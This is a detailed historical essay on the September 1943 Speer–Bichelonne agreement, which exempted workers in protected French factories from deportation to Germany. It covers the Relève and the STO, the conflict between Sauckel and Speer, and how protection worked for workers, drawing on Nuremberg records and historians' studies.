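# Protected factories under the 1943 Speer–Bichelonne agreement and the deportation of workers to Germany

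## Why were French workers being sent to Germany, and who was competing for them?

In September 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, and Jean Bichelonne, industry minister in France's Vichy government, agreed that Germany would stop taking workers from French factories that produced for German needs. These plants became known as protected factories (*Sperrbetriebe*, or S-Betriebe). By then Germany had been demanding French workers by the hundred thousand for more than a year, first as volunteers and then as conscripts. About 600,000 to 650,000 workers went to Germany between June 1942 and July 1944. Only the Soviet Union and Poland supplied more forced labor, and no country supplied more skilled workers.

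### How Germany governed France

Germany and France signed an armistice on 22 June 1940. German troops held the north and the Atlantic coast, about three-fifths of the country. A French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, based in Vichy, kept the rest until November 1942, when the Germans occupied that too. Formally, Vichy administered the whole country throughout. But Article 3 of the armistice gave Germany "all the rights of the occupying power" in its zone and obliged French officials to support German orders. Radtke-Delacor, in *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft« in Frankreich*, reads the wording as deliberately vague, letting the occupiers claim economic powers beyond the Hague rules on land warfare.

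The German military commander in Paris, whose staff worked from the Hotel Majestic, started with around 1,500 administrative officials for more than 20 million people. Germany had a thinner staff only in Denmark. The small staff was deliberate. Under what the Germans called "supervisory administration", French ministries and prefects would do the work under German direction. Elmar Michel, who ran the economic department and from August 1942 the whole administrative staff, saw two advantages in this. It saved German specialists, and it left the French government answerable to its own people for measures that were often harsh. But it also left the Germans dependent on French cooperation, and Michel complained to Berlin that he had too few people for the job. Radtke-Delacor remarks that the French could hardly fail to notice this dependence.

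Vichy meanwhile created much of the administration that the Germans needed. It set up a powerful ministry of industrial production, which Bichelonne headed from April 1942, and a central office that rationed raw materials. Under close German supervision, that office gave firms with German customers priority for materials and energy. French factories therefore had a reason to accept German orders well before anyone threatened to take their workers.

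At the end of the 1930s, France had 164 labor inspectors, who handled safety, working hours and the settling of strikes. *L'inspection du travail et la main-d'œuvre sous l'Occupation* (De Taillac, 2020) traces how their role changed. In the summer of 1940, when more than a million people were out of work and about two million men were away as prisoners of war, Vichy put the inspectorate in charge of the job-placement offices to get the country working again. By the summer of 1942, the same officials were carrying out German labor policy.

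French prisoners of war were the first large group of French workers in Germany. According to *Les prisonniers de guerre français dans l'industrie de guerre du Reich (1940-1945)* (2018), Germany moved 1.8 million of them inside its borders to work.

### Sauckel and Speer

Until late 1941 Germany exploited France systematically but within limits. Radtke-Delacor (2001), in *Produire pour le Reich*, connects the end of these limits with the failure of the quick war outside Moscow and the turn to total war. The army had to draw more soldiers from German factories, which then needed workers to replace them.

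In March 1942 Hitler made Fritz Sauckel, the Nazi party's regional leader in Thuringia, plenipotentiary for labor, with the job of finding workers. His success depended only on how many he delivered to Germany. Speer, who had become armaments minister in February 1942, was responsible for output. He also ran the Organisation Todt, the construction corps that was building the Atlantic Wall along the coast.

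Speer did not defend French workers from the start. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), a record of the trial of the major German war criminals, includes a note of a telephone call he made from Hitler's headquarters on 4 January 1943. He passed on Hitler's decision that the Germans need no longer show the French any particular regard when recruiting skilled and auxiliary workers in France, and could use harsher measures. Eight months later he signed an agreement to leave many such workers where they were.

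Meanwhile, Germany was having more goods made in France. Michel had already written in August 1942 that German armament orders there were larger and more urgent than before. If a fitter working on one of these orders in a Paris suburb was sent to Bremen, work on the order suffered, and Germany had to transport him, house him in a camp and settle him into an unfamiliar plant. The move might still have been worthwhile if the German plant was short of exactly his trade. But from 1943 Speer was also turning the German armaments offices in France into a strong organization for steering the economy there, so taking workers from French plants increasingly hurt his own program.

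Neither man's position was absolute. When Sauckel set out for Paris in February 1943, he told Hitler that he would find workers for French farms and for the armament programs under way in France, as well as those he meant to bring to Germany. He was also supplying the Organisation Todt. In a May 1943 telegram to Hitler, in the trial record of the Nuremberg Trials Project, he reported that its workforce in the West had grown from 66,701 to 248,200 in the year to the end of March, though he was defending his own performance. German factories, French factories with German orders, coastal fortifications and farms were all drawing on the same population, which was already missing its prisoners of war.

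### From volunteers to conscripts

Before the spring of 1942 Germany relied on volunteers, and fewer than 100,000 French workers had gone. Sauckel came to Paris in June to ask for 150,000 skilled men. The French ministers were unwilling to introduce conscription, so the two sides agreed to an exchange. On 22 June Pierre Laval, who had returned to head the government in April, announced the Relève ("relief"), under which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three workers who went.

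Few workers volunteered, and on 26 August Michel wrote to the French official responsible for economic relations with Germany that voluntary recruitment had failed. He reminded the official that Sauckel had been promised 350,000 workers, including 150,000 metalworkers, well above the June figure of 150,000 specialists. He then set out the decrees he wanted. Workers would need official consent to change jobs, and people without full employment would have to register. The state would gain the power to direct labor both to Germany and to French plants making goods whose production had been transferred from Germany. Firms would have to train more young skilled workers, presumably because Michel expected a shortage of them.

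The French law followed nine days later, on 4 September 1942. It made men aged 18 to 50 and single women aged 21 to 35 liable for any work the government thought necessary. It also froze people in their jobs. The French prosecutor Herzog, whose speech the Nuremberg Trials Project reproduces, said the freeze served to count the workers fit for Germany and to stop them from using a real or invented job to escape.

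By the end of the year about 240,000 workers had gone to Germany and some 80,000 prisoners had come home, fewer than one in twenty of the prisoners Germany had taken. Herzog called the operation a failure, while Sauckel told Hitler that he had completed the first French program by the end of December. They were judging different things, since volunteering had failed and compulsion had then produced most of the numbers. In a sample of 851 French male civilian workers from the residents' register of Bremen, a port with large armaments works, 16 had arrived during the ten weeks or so of the voluntary Relève and 325 in the five months after the September law.

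Sauckel was back in Paris on 11 January 1943. He told the German labor officials there that the front needed 700,000 soldiers and that armaments plants in Germany would have to give up 200,000 key workers by the end of March. He wanted 150,000 skilled and 100,000 unskilled workers from France by the middle of March.

To raise these 250,000, Vichy created the Service du travail obligatoire (STO), a compulsory labor service, with the law of 16 February 1943. The first men liable were those born from 1920 to 1922. Until then the draft had fallen on industrial workers, and the Germans had argued that it was unfair for one class to bear it alone. Now students and farmers' sons were liable too, though many at first had exemptions or deferments.

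Herzog, the prosecutor, told the court that Sauckel had imposed this law. On the day it appeared, Sauckel boasted to the Central Planning Board in Berlin that he had talked Laval into it after difficult discussions. The board, led by Speer, allocated raw materials and discussed labor needs. Herzog and Sauckel each had a motive to stress German pressure, Herzog to convict Sauckel and Sauckel to impress his colleagues. Still, it was a French law, and French officials applied it. France was the only occupied country whose people went to forced labor in Germany under the laws of their own state.

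The law took several tens of thousands of young men in February and March, according to Herzog. They were only part of the second levy, because the Germans also kept taking older workers. Of the 95 men in the Bremen sample who arrived between late February and late April, 38 were not born in the three years the law covered.

The pace dropped in April. Sauckel immediately asked for 120,000 more workers in May and 100,000 in June. On 5 June the whole class of 1942, mostly men born in 1922, was called up and lost its exemptions. On 27 June Sauckel asked Hitler for 500,000 French men and women for Germany by the end of the year, and another million for war work in France. Hitler approved, and on 6 August the Germans demanded the 500,000 from Vichy.

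| Period | What Germany asked for | Who went |
|---|---|---|
| Up to spring 1942 | Volunteers | Fewer than 100,000 |
| June to December 1942 | 150,000 skilled workers, then 350,000 workers in all | About 240,000 |
| January to March 1943 | 250,000 | Several tens of thousands of young men under the STO law, besides older workers |
| May and June 1943 | 220,000 | Short of the demand |
| August to December 1943 | 500,000 | Far short of the demand |

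Germany's demands in 1943 added up to 970,000 workers. If about 240,000 of the 600,000 to 650,000 workers who went to Germany had gone by the end of 1942, at most about 410,000 went in the following nineteen months, well under half the number demanded.

### Empty benches and men in hiding

French metalworkers were, to a large extent, already working for Germany. The rationing office favored firms with German orders, so those firms made up a disproportionate share of the engineering shops that still had metal to work. A levy on metalworkers therefore moved men from German orders in France to German orders in Germany. French industry was also short of materials, power and transport, but the shortage of skilled workers became severe. Sauckel partly acknowledged the difficulty in his June letter, writing that the labor reserves of the occupied territories were already largely in use. The next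 half million workers would therefore have to leave jobs that somebody in the German war economy wanted done.

Young men had begun to go into hiding to evade the draft, and those who did were called *réfractaires*. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, the occupation authorities had circulars issued that barred anyone who had dodged the STO census from renewing his food and clothing cards. He then had to rely on relatives, farmers or forgers. Nearly 200,000 men still went into hiding, and about a quarter of them became full-time members of the Resistance. For Germany, this was worse than leaving them alone, since men in hiding produced nothing.

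The number of workers who failed to return from home leave gives a rough measure of how quickly the mood turned. In April 1943 Sauckel arranged for prisoners of war to become nominally free civilian workers, which let Germany employ them in armaments plants without openly breaking the Geneva Convention. The offer included home leave. Of the first 1,000 men to go on leave, that April, 43 failed to return. Of the 8,000 who went in August, 2,000 failed to return, and the Germans did not send a third group.

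### Armaments plants and preferred plants

Before September 1943, the Germans favored two classes of factory in France, the armaments plant (*Rüstungsbetrieb*, or Rü-Betrieb) and the preferred plant (*Vorzugsbetrieb*, or V-Betrieb). Firms in either class could offer their workers some protection from deportation, which gave many managers a strong practical reason to accept German work, whatever they thought of Germany.

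It is hard to say how well the protection held in a given town, but its weak points are fairly clear. It did not cover workers in plants outside the two protected classes, and the occupiers were inclined to close weaker firms to free their workers. Within those classes, it had to withstand levies aimed at the skilled metalworkers employed in armaments plants. After January 1943, the labor officials who filled those levies also had Hitler's permission to be rough.

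The STO added another problem because it called men up by year of birth, whereas protection depended on the employer. After the exemptions for the class of 1942 ended, a 21-year-old turner could hardly count on his employer's status to keep him at home. Of the 45 men in the Bremen sample who arrived between late April and late September 1943, 27 had been born in 1922.

The German offices also disagreed among themselves. Four supreme authorities in Berlin had a say over the war economy, and their branches in France did much of the same work. Radtke-Delacor points out that an outsider could therefore play one against another. An armaments office might want a factory to keep its workers while Sauckel's recruiters had a quota to fill from the same town. Until the quarrel between Speer and Sauckel came into the open, a plant manager had no promise that bound both the armaments office and the recruiters.

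## What did Speer and Bichelonne agree in September 1943, and why?

In May 1943 Speer complained to Sauckel that the levies were driving French workers out of factories with German orders. At a conference in Paris in July, he proposed naming certain plants as protected and guaranteeing them against levies, which would make them more attractive to French workers. His memoir, *Inside the Third Reich* (Speer, 1970), quotes the entry in his office journal for 23 July that records this proposal.

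Speer could do much more with this idea after 2 September, when he became minister for armaments and war production. Until then the economics ministry had largely controlled civilian industry. According to his Nuremberg testimony in the records of the Nuremberg Trials Project, he now also submitted the labor demands for mining, chemicals and most other production. That meant he could close a German shoe factory, move its workers into armaments and order the shoes from France. He invited Bichelonne to Berlin almost at once.

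### The talks in Berlin

Speer had to argue with the German Foreign Office, and then appeal to Hitler, before Bichelonne could come as a state visitor and stay in the government guest house. Five days before the visit, Speer got Hitler's consent to a production planning council for Europe, in which France would be an equal member. Speer adds that Germany would of course have had the final say.

Accounts place the visit in mid-September but differ by a few days. Speer says he received Bichelonne on the 17th, a Friday. He also says the two men spent "the weekend" at the sculptor Arno Breker's country house after the talks, and that he told Sauckel's staff the result on the Monday. If he meant the weekend that began the next day, the negotiations were very short, and Sauckel's staff heard on 20 September.

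The formal talks covered production but not labor, and the two sides agreed on a program for moving orders from Germany to France. On the last day Bichelonne asked to see Speer alone. He explained that Laval had forbidden him to discuss the transport of workers to Germany, and that Sauckel was behind the ban. He asked whether Speer would discuss it anyway, and Speer said he would.

Speer gave two accounts of what followed, and one of his officials gave a third. In Speer's memoir, Bichelonne describes his worries, and Speer asks whether protecting French plants from deportations would help. Bichelonne replies with relief that it would solve all his problems, but warns that the transfer of workers to Germany would then virtually cease. In Speer's 1946 account, given under oath and reproduced by the Nuremberg Trials Project, it is Bichelonne who points out that their program cannot work if recruitment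 continues at its present rate, and Speer agrees.

The official gave the earliest version when he answered Sauckel at the Central Planning Board in the first half of 1944. The minutes appear in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*. He said that Speer asked whether Bichelonne could find the labor for so large a program, and that the idea of protected plants grew out of the answer. The idea can't have originated there, since Speer had proposed it in Paris two months before. But Speer may well have let Bichelonne arrive at it. A French minister who had asked for protection would have more reason to make the production program work than one who had merely accepted it.

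All three accounts come from Germans with something to defend. Bichelonne died in an SS hospital in Germany in December 1944 and never gave evidence. The accounts agree that Speer and Bichelonne tied labor to production, and Speer's two versions agree that both men expected the arrangement to cut off recruitment for Germany.

It is less clear whether Bichelonne defied Laval. In July 1943 the German embassy in Paris had told Berlin that Laval could rely completely on the loyalty of only two ministers, one of them Bichelonne. It would be odd for so loyal a minister to make such a large agreement against Laval's wishes. Laval may have been content to forbid discussion of the subject, which satisfied Sauckel, and then accept the outcome. By March 1944, by Sauckel's own account, Laval was refusing to give him any more men.

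### What they put in writing and what they promised

The program for transferred production covered ordinary goods for German civilians, such as clothing, shoes, textiles and furniture, and some goods for the armed forces. France would make most of them, and Belgium and the Netherlands would make some. According to Speer, factories in the West that could do such work were idle because they had no raw materials.

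The second part of the agreement exempted anyone employed in a protected factory from the labor draft for Germany. Even a man who had already received his call-up could take a job in one of these factories instead, and the labor authorities could not remove him. This last provision did the most damage to Sauckel because it let workers outside the protected factories escape the draft by moving to them.

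Speer also asked Sauckel's staff to concentrate on getting workers back into French factories, and promised to count the people they placed there toward their quota for German armaments. On paper, Sauckel could then meet his target without sending anyone to Germany.

It is less clear what anyone signed. In court, Speer said he had given Bichelonne his word to keep to the principle for a long period. In his memoir, he describes placards for the protected factories that promised immunity from the levies and carried a facsimile of his signature. The 1944 official told Sauckel that Germany had solemnly given its promise, backed by his minister's signature, which could refer to the placards or to some other document. Speer quoted no text that both ministers had signed. He wrote that they had reached a far-reaching agreement "basically without the backing of our superiors".

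Speer got that backing afterwards, at least on the German side. About ten days later he went to Hitler's headquarters, hoping to report before Sauckel did. Hitler approved the arrangement and was ready to accept some loss of production from strikes or riots. But by the end of July Hitler had already approved Sauckel's request for another 500,000 French workers, and nothing in Speer's account suggests that he withdrew that approval. The promise to French workers therefore depended on Speer's standing with Hitler, which Speer says first suffered serious damage in October 1943.

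### How much of French industry it covered

Speer told the Nuremberg tribunal that he and Bichelonne had agreed to protect the entire production of France, from coal to the finished product. (The transcript reads "gold", probably a slip for "coal".) This is broader than most of his and his ministry's other statements. In July he had proposed protecting at least the French factories working for Germany. According to the memoir, he and the German military commander in France were to set up protected plants throughout the country, and the number of plants reached ten thousand only "in the end". The official of 1944 gave a narrower reason for the exemption, which was that a man in a protected plant was already working for Germany. That reason would not have applied to many French employers if the agreement had protected them all.

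An archival letter may support the same conclusion. On 9 November 1943, more than seven weeks after the talks, a French official named Guérard wrote to the German general von Neubronn about protecting industries in the southern zone that worked for the Germans. The European Holocaust Research Infrastructure catalogues the letter as *lettre de Guérard au général Von Neubronn*. If Guérard meant protection from the labor draft, the two sides were still settling which plants to protect, and were discussing only those working for the Germans. But the catalogue title does not specify the threat, and he might have been worried about sabotage.

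Speer's broad claim still had some basis. A factory making shoes for Germany needs leather, coal and trains, and its workers need to eat. Speer recalled that the plan required him to strengthen French basic industry and to secure transport and food. Each supplier could then argue that it too was indirectly working for Germany. The September promise probably covered plants with German work, and this argument was used repeatedly to extend it. Speer described the scheme at its widest as if those had been its original terms, which gave him a better defense against the charge of deporting foreign workers.

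In another sweeping claim in court, Speer said that his program had produced "no armament goods; only consumer goods" in France, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project. That may fairly describe the orders he planned to move in September 1943, but it poorly describes what French factories were making for Germany. Lessmann (1990) studied the car maker Peugeot in *Industriebeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und Frankreich während der deutschen Besatzung 1940-1944*. In March 1943 Speer put the firm under the technical direction of Volkswagen, which wanted it to make tracks, wheels and suspension parts for tanks, and parts for aircraft engines. Renault made track links for German tanks. Of the 18,995 motor vehicles that France built in 1943, 17,281 were trucks.

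Lessmann's figures also count against the memoir's claim that French industry had scarcely helped Germany until the spring of 1943. French car firms made more vehicles for Germany in 1941 and 1942 than in 1943 and 1944. Speer's July proposal to protect the factories already working for Germany would have covered plants like these. So the agreement combined a new plan for civilian goods with protection that military suppliers could also use.

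### What Speer hoped to gain

Speer argued that Germany lost more workers in France through the levies than it gained at home. He told the tribunal that 400,000 workers had gone from France to Germany, while the number of people in France working for Germany had fallen by 450,000. French production as a whole had lost 800,000 workers. He gave these figures in his own defence, and they may be too neat. But the levies could plausibly have had this effect, because one man's deportation could frighten several others away from the same factory.

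Speer said he had seen no obvious disadvantage in Sauckel's methods until the spring of 1943, when more workers began to refuse. He connected this with the defeat at Stalingrad and the heavier bombing of Germany. *La France et les Français devant le service du travail obligatoire*, a French doctoral thesis, puts mass disobedience somewhat later, in a second phase that followed the summer of 1943. By that dating, Speer and Bichelonne met just as evasion was becoming widespread.

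Speer could have responded to these losses by asking Sauckel for restraint, but his larger aim was to get more out of Germany's own workforce. On 6 October 1943 he told the party's regional leaders at Posen that six million Germans were making consumer goods and that 1.5 million of them had to move into armaments. In court he put the target at one million. France was to make the consumer goods that the transferred workers had been producing.

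Speer told the tribunal that he preferred workers from German consumer industries to deported Frenchmen because converting a German textile mill to armaments gave him its floor space, managers and electricity along with its workers. Conscripts came with none of these and also needed housing. Consumer industries had received no foreign workers because they ranked low in the war economy, so nearly all their workers were German, and Speer rated Germans much more highly for armaments work. The official who answered Sauckel in 1944 added that German plants were short of supervisors. He said that only Germans could fill those posts, and that even a German without much technical skill would strengthen a workforce.

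Suppose a German furniture factory employed 500 people. Under Sauckel's system, it kept making furniture while a nearby aircraft plant waited for 500 Frenchmen, some of whom never came. Speer's system had the furniture factory switch to aircraft parts with its existing staff, while a French workshop made the furniture and sent it to Germany, so no workers had to leave their own country.

Speer admitted some of the plan's disadvantages for Germany. Converting a plant meant taking out its machines, and he reckoned that changing it back after the war would take six to eight months. Meanwhile French firms would have kept their machines and gained customers. He told the leaders at Posen that France would start the peace in a favorable position, and that Germans would have to make the greater sacrifice if they wanted to win. The leaders had been protecting the consumer goods factories in their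 own districts, and they were furious when he gave them two weeks to respond to his requests for closures, after which he would order the closures himself. Bichelonne's cooperation was enough for the French half of the plan, but unless the leaders cooperated in closing German factories, the transfer would free far fewer workers.

Speer was partly returning to an older policy. Radtke-Delacor distinguishes between plunder, the revival of production inside France, and the seizure of people for forced labor in Germany. Reviving production was the usual German policy for most of the occupation, interrupted by the mass labor levies of 1942 and 1943. Speer added a guarantee to the individual worker. Earlier orders had given French firms materials and some claim to keep their staff, but no minister in Berlin had personally promised that the staff would stay.

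### What Bichelonne hoped to gain

Bichelonne was 38, the same age as Speer. He came from Bordeaux and had studied at the École Polytechnique, the state engineering school that trained many of France's senior officials. In 1939 he became chief of staff to the armaments minister, Raoul Dautry. After France's defeat he ran the central office that rationed raw materials, so he already knew which French firms depended on German orders. People who dealt with him remarked on his memory and command of detail.

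As minister, Bichelonne was responsible for keeping French factories running, and the labor levies were taking their workers. He needed an argument that would appeal to Speer as Germany's armaments minister. According to Speer's official, when Speer asked whether France could staff the new program, Bichelonne replied that he would get people to work in French plants if they were not "running away into the woods for fear of being deported to Germany".

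According to the reply, Germany had caused the labor shortage itself. France still had workers, but the levies had led them to avoid any workplace where recruiters might look. They would return if Germany guaranteed that workers in certain plants would not be deported. Sauckel later complained that the protected plants sucked in labor like a pump, and the official answered that Speer had meant them to. The plants attracted workers because people outside them still faced deportation.

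Bichelonne may not have used those exact words. The official repeated them months later, while trying to win an argument, and Speer used the same image at Nuremberg to explain his own dislike of force. By 1944 it may have been how Speer's ministry talked about the problem. But it fits Bichelonne's position. He could not expect to persuade Speer on moral grounds, so it made sense to argue that deportation was wasteful.

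The production program also offered idle factories work and a supply of materials, and much of the work would be on civilian goods that they could keep making after the war. Speer thought the French were glad of the chance to resume peacetime production during the war. For Bichelonne, the drawback was that French industry would become even more useful to Germany.

### Technician or convinced partner

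Several Vichy figures described Bichelonne in their memoirs as a brilliant technician with no understanding of politics. The economist Alfred Sauvy compared his story to *The Bridge over the River Kwai*, in which a captured British colonel builds an excellent railway bridge for the Japanese. On this view, Bichelonne loved order and efficiency so much that he lost sight of whom they served. Speer similarly portrayed himself and Bichelonne as two young ministers lost in dreams of a Europe so integrated that its borders no longer mattered.

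Radtke-Delacor rejects this picture, citing sources from the time. In 1942 Bichelonne published an article in a German economics journal on French policy within the "new Europe". That December he was the only minister to go with Laval to see Hitler, and the German embassy reported that he sincerely supported Laval's policy and defended it energetically. By March 1943 there was talk that he wanted to head the government. He opposed parliamentary democracy and believed that only an authoritarian state could run a planned economy. Most importantly, he remained in office until the regime collapsed, while other Vichy technocrats, whose collaboration had been more opportunistic, left after the war turned against Germany in the winter of 1942 to 1943. Alan Milward, a historian of the occupation economy, had already argued in 1970 that Bichelonne knew what he was doing and believed that France could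 be saved only together with Germany.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A French minister writing for a German journal was unlikely to criticize the new Europe, and an embassy that had staked its reputation on collaboration liked to report sincere collaborators. His decision to stay is stronger evidence, because although a man who cared only about production might also have stayed, by 1943 he would have had to ignore a great deal to do so.

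Bichelonne's motives aren't clear from the agreement alone, because anyone in his post would have wanted it. A patriot would have welcomed keeping French workers at home, and a technician would have been pleased to keep the factories busy. For someone who believed in a German-led Europe, it also offered a state visit and a seat on a planning council. But Bichelonne doesn't seem to have acted naively. He knew about Laval's ban and found a way past it. If Speer's account is right, he also saw at once that the arrangement would nearly end the transfer of workers to Germany, and said so. He may have been carried away by planning, but he understood the politics of the bargain quite well, so Sauvy's explanation seems the weaker of the two.

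Bichelonne probably misjudged Germany. He seems to have thought that France would earn a partner's place by being useful. In August 1942 Göring had told the officials who ran the occupied countries that the French would deliver until they could deliver no more, and that if they did so willingly he would call it collaboration. Speer was more courteous, and he later claimed that he would even have tried to prevent Hitler from carving up France. But Germany would have had the final say on the council he offered Bichelonne.

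## How did a factory become protected, and what did that mean for its workers?

Speer's promise covered factories, and it protected workers only if they were employed in one that qualified. Officials in France therefore had to decide which factories qualified, and a worker's safety from deportation depended on his employer's standing with the Germans.

### Choosing the plants

Speer and the German military commander in France, who both wanted French factories to produce more, chose which ones to protect. According to Speer, Sauckel had no part in the decision, though his recruiters lost potential workers whenever another plant gained protection.

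The German armaments offices in the provinces could judge individual workshops, which a minister in Berlin or a general in Paris could hardly do. One was at Montbéliard, near the Swiss border. The office's war diary, the Bundesarchiv's *Kriegstagebuch der Rüstungsaußenstelle Monbéliard (des Rüstungskommandos Besancon)*, identifies it as a branch of the armaments command in Besançon, which belonged to the inspectorate for northeastern France. In the last three months of 1943 the Montbéliard staff noted sabotage in the boiler shop of the Alsthom works at Belfort and discussed a manufacturing job with Japy Frères. They dealt with local firms directly, so they knew which ones had German work. They probably did much of the screening of factories for protected status, though this is an inference from their ordinary duties.

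Several people had reason to propose a plant for protection. The manager wanted to keep his staff, and the French industry ministry wanted to keep factories open. Guérard's letter of November 1943 suggests that French officials also requested protection for whole groups of firms. A German customer was probably the most useful sponsor, because he could tell the armaments office which delivery would be late if recruiters took the plant's workers.

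Speer did not tell the tribunal what share of a factory's output had to go to Germany. His official's justification, that a man in a protected plant was already working for Germany, was convincing for a factory with only German orders but much less so for one that sold most of its goods in France.

The share of German work mattered a great deal because the exemption covered everyone on the payroll, including canteen cooks and men who worked only on French orders. A manager with some German work could protect far more people than that work required, provided that the Germans accepted his factory.

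The Germans also exempted individuals. According to a police report on workers recruited for Germany in the Var, a southern department, the Germans kept back two men who had already been called up because they considered them indispensable to the Air Liquide plant at La Seyne. The report, held by the Archives du Var, dates from February of 1943 or 1944. Someone had to argue for each such exemption, whereas factory protection covered the whole workforce, so recruiters could no longer take the less valuable half.

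Before September 1943, a firm's German connections could do little to keep its workers from being sent to Germany. Jean Vernier, who worked at the Peugeot car factory in Sochaux, left for Germany under the STO in March 1943 and returned in August 1945, according to the Archives nationales du monde du travail's *Travailler en temps de guerre* (2025). Volkswagen took over Peugeot's technical direction that March and had a direct interest in keeping the firm staffed, but Vernier still had to go. Under the September rule, protected status for the Sochaux factory would have kept him in France whatever his job there.

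### Suppliers, power stations and farms

Speer's phrase about protecting everything from coal to the finished product clearly covered mines and subcontractors. The narrower justification covered them only if their coal or parts ended up in goods for Germany. A foundry that cast parts for a protected machine works had a good case for protection, while one that cast stoves for French kitchens had a weaker case unless it could show that its customers included people in protected factories.

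Power stations were an awkward case because the men building them delivered nothing to Germany, but the factories that did needed the electricity. Taking the builders to Germany would have delayed the program of moving work to France almost as surely as taking the factory workers. In minutes held by the Mazal Library, a speaker defending that program expected new water power to raise the French electricity supply by 25 percent by the middle of 1944. He said hydroelectric stations would be able to supply the equivalent of half of current French production by the end of the year.

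Speer's program depended on both railways and farms, but he spoke of protecting industry. A locomotive repair shop might well have qualified as a factory, but the September agreement offered no obvious protection to a signalman or a farm laborer, who had to rely on whatever exemption his occupation carried.

### How long protection lasted

Speer's promise to Bichelonne had no fixed term, so the scheme could come up for discussion whenever Sauckel got a hearing, as happened within four months. In his note of a conference with Hitler on 1–4 January 1944, which the Mazal Library reproduces in part, Speer recorded that he had told Hitler about his dispute with Sauckel. Speer wanted to make fuller use of French industry and place about a million more workers there, while Sauckel wanted workers brought to Germany first. Speer testified that he continued to protect the factories afterwards.

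A plant could lose its protection if its German orders ended, because those orders were the main reason for sparing its workers. The Germans could also close it for lack of coal or metal, and its workers then lost their protection. Managers and workers likely to be called up therefore had to worry about the plant's next order as well as its current one.

### How many factories and workers

The figures measure different things, and only one of them counts protected factories.

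| Date | Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1942 | About 845,000 people | Bundesarchiv | French people working in France for the Organisation Todt, the German forces and the defence industry |
| January 1944 | About 1 million people | Speer, to Hitler | Additional workers he wanted to place in French industry |
| "In the end" | 10,000 factories | Speer, in his memoir | Protected factories in France |

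The first figure, from the Bundesarchiv, dates from well before the agreement and includes many people who did not work in factories, such as laborers on German building sites. It shows how many French people were already working for Germany in France, and so roughly what workforce Speer had to build on, but it is not an estimate of the protected workforce. Speer proposed the January 1944 figure as a target while arguing with Sauckel, and he had a strong reason to make it large.

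Long after the war, Speer recalled that 10,000 factories had been protected. If they had employed an average of only 50 people each, half a million workers would have been protected, and at 100 each, a million. These averages are only illustrations, but the protected workforce was very probably in the hundreds of thousands. The 10,000 must also have included a great many small firms, since France had far fewer plants the size of Renault or Peugeot, so protection seems to have eventually spread far beyond the big armaments suppliers.

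Other counts from the period have a similar gap. The International Labour Office cites an estimate of 8.6 million foreigners, including prisoners of war, employed in Germany by January 1944. It describes those who worked for Germany under German control elsewhere, mostly in their own countries, only as "millions of others".

### A worker's papers and duties

Speer's placards identified a protected factory, but a worker whom the police stopped on his way home needed a paper of his own. Vichy had been preparing, since before the agreement, a work card for young men in the age groups liable to the STO. EHRI catalogues a note about the card that the head of government sent to his ministers on 4 June 1943.

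The note came more than three months before the talks in Berlin, so the card cannot have been designed for Speer's factories. But once protection depended on a man's employer, the police would presumably ask to see a card showing his labor status. Older workers fell outside the STO age groups and may have had to rely on a certificate from the factory.

Protection from deportation gave workers little freedom in France. The law of September 1942 had already frozen people in their jobs. De Taillac says that the compulsory labor laws of 1942 and 1943 also applied to work inside France, notably on the Atlantic Wall, so the state could order men into French workplaces as well as send them to Germany. In a protected factory, longtime employees and men sent there under orders might have the same exemption.

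Vichy had also loosened the rules on working hours. In August 1940, it let prefects shorten the working week to reduce unemployment by spreading the work among more people. The same measures allowed employers 75 hours of overtime a year without official permission and abolished the higher rate of pay for it. By 1943 labor was scarce, and managers with German deadlines had more use for the overtime than for the shorter week. Speer's promise concerned only deportation and did not cover workers' pay or hours.

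Protected status also made dismissal more frightening, because a man who lost his job could lose his defense against a transfer to Germany as well as his wages. Everyone in the workshop could work this out without a threat from the manager, and had to consider it before striking or even complaining about the hours.

### Moving into a protected factory

An invented case shows how Speer's rule on men who had already received their call-up was supposed to work.

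A turner born in 1922 repairs farm machinery in a village outside Besançon. In October 1943 he is ordered to leave for Germany. His employer has no German work and cannot protect him, so he applies to a protected machine shop in the city, which is short of turners and hires him. Under Speer's rule, the labor office must now leave him there. The shop gains a skilled worker it might never otherwise have attracted, while the village loses its mechanic and Sauckel's recruiters lose a man they could have sent to Germany. If the shop dismisses him in December, he loses his protection and, at 21, can again be ordered to go.

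The rule was hard to reconcile with the 1942 freeze, since the turner was changing jobs. An official presumably had to approve the move. De Taillac describes how a new general commissariat for the STO took over these matters from the labor inspectorate during 1943. The decision could therefore fall to an administration that had little reason to make the move easy, since its main task was to find men for Germany.

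But local officials seem to have read the agreement generously. Sauckel told the Central Planning Board that his own offices in France had reported, "Everything is at an end here, it is useless to go on" (Nuremberg Trials Project). The offices said all the prefectures were announcing that French workers would now be employed only in France and no longer had to go to Germany.

This went well beyond a promise limited to certain factories. Sauckel was complaining about Speer at the time and may have exaggerated, but the report is plausible because a prefect who disliked rounding up workers could now cite a German minister as his reason for making little effort.

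More people needed a protected job as Vichy widened the draft. EHRI's *Service du Travail Obligatoire* records that Laval, disappointed that only half of the first age group had gone, extended liability to men aged 18 to 60 and childless women aged 18 to 45. To gain protection, a student or a farmer's son had to find a manager willing to take him on as a factory worker, probably an unskilled one.

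This was unfair, and many French people were quick to notice. The STO had extended the labor draft beyond industrial workers, but a job in a protected factory could now exempt someone from it. The thesis *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)* finds that people seemed less concerned with evading the draft than with making sure it fell equally on everyone.

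### Could a réfractaire come back?

As Speer stated it, the rule did not exclude a réfractaire, a man who had ignored his call-up and gone into hiding. According to Speer's official, the rule was largely meant to bring such men back. But Speer described only limits on the labor authorities. He did not say that the police would overlook the earlier offense, and a réfractaire had to give his name and show papers when he applied for a job.

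The thesis groups protected jobs slightly differently, with tactics such as using false medical certificates and joining the police. It uses the word *refusance* for these ways of refusing the STO without going underground. On that view, a protected job was mainly an alternative to hiding, and the best time to take one was before the departure date on the call-up order.

A man already in hiding could probably regularize his position in some places if a manager asked few questions and an official supplied the missing papers. De Taillac describes disobedience and "bureaucratic sabotage" among labor inspectors in this period, so some officials were willing to help. But the réfractaire had to find one of them before he met a less helpful official, and staying on a farm may well have looked safer.

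### Did the promise hold?

Speer said he kept his word to Bichelonne despite every difficulty. A sample of 851 French civilian workers in Bremen, published by Bories Sawala (2023), offers a small independent check. Of these men, 14 arrived between 21 September 1943 and 3 February 1944, after the agreement, compared with 45 in the five months before it.

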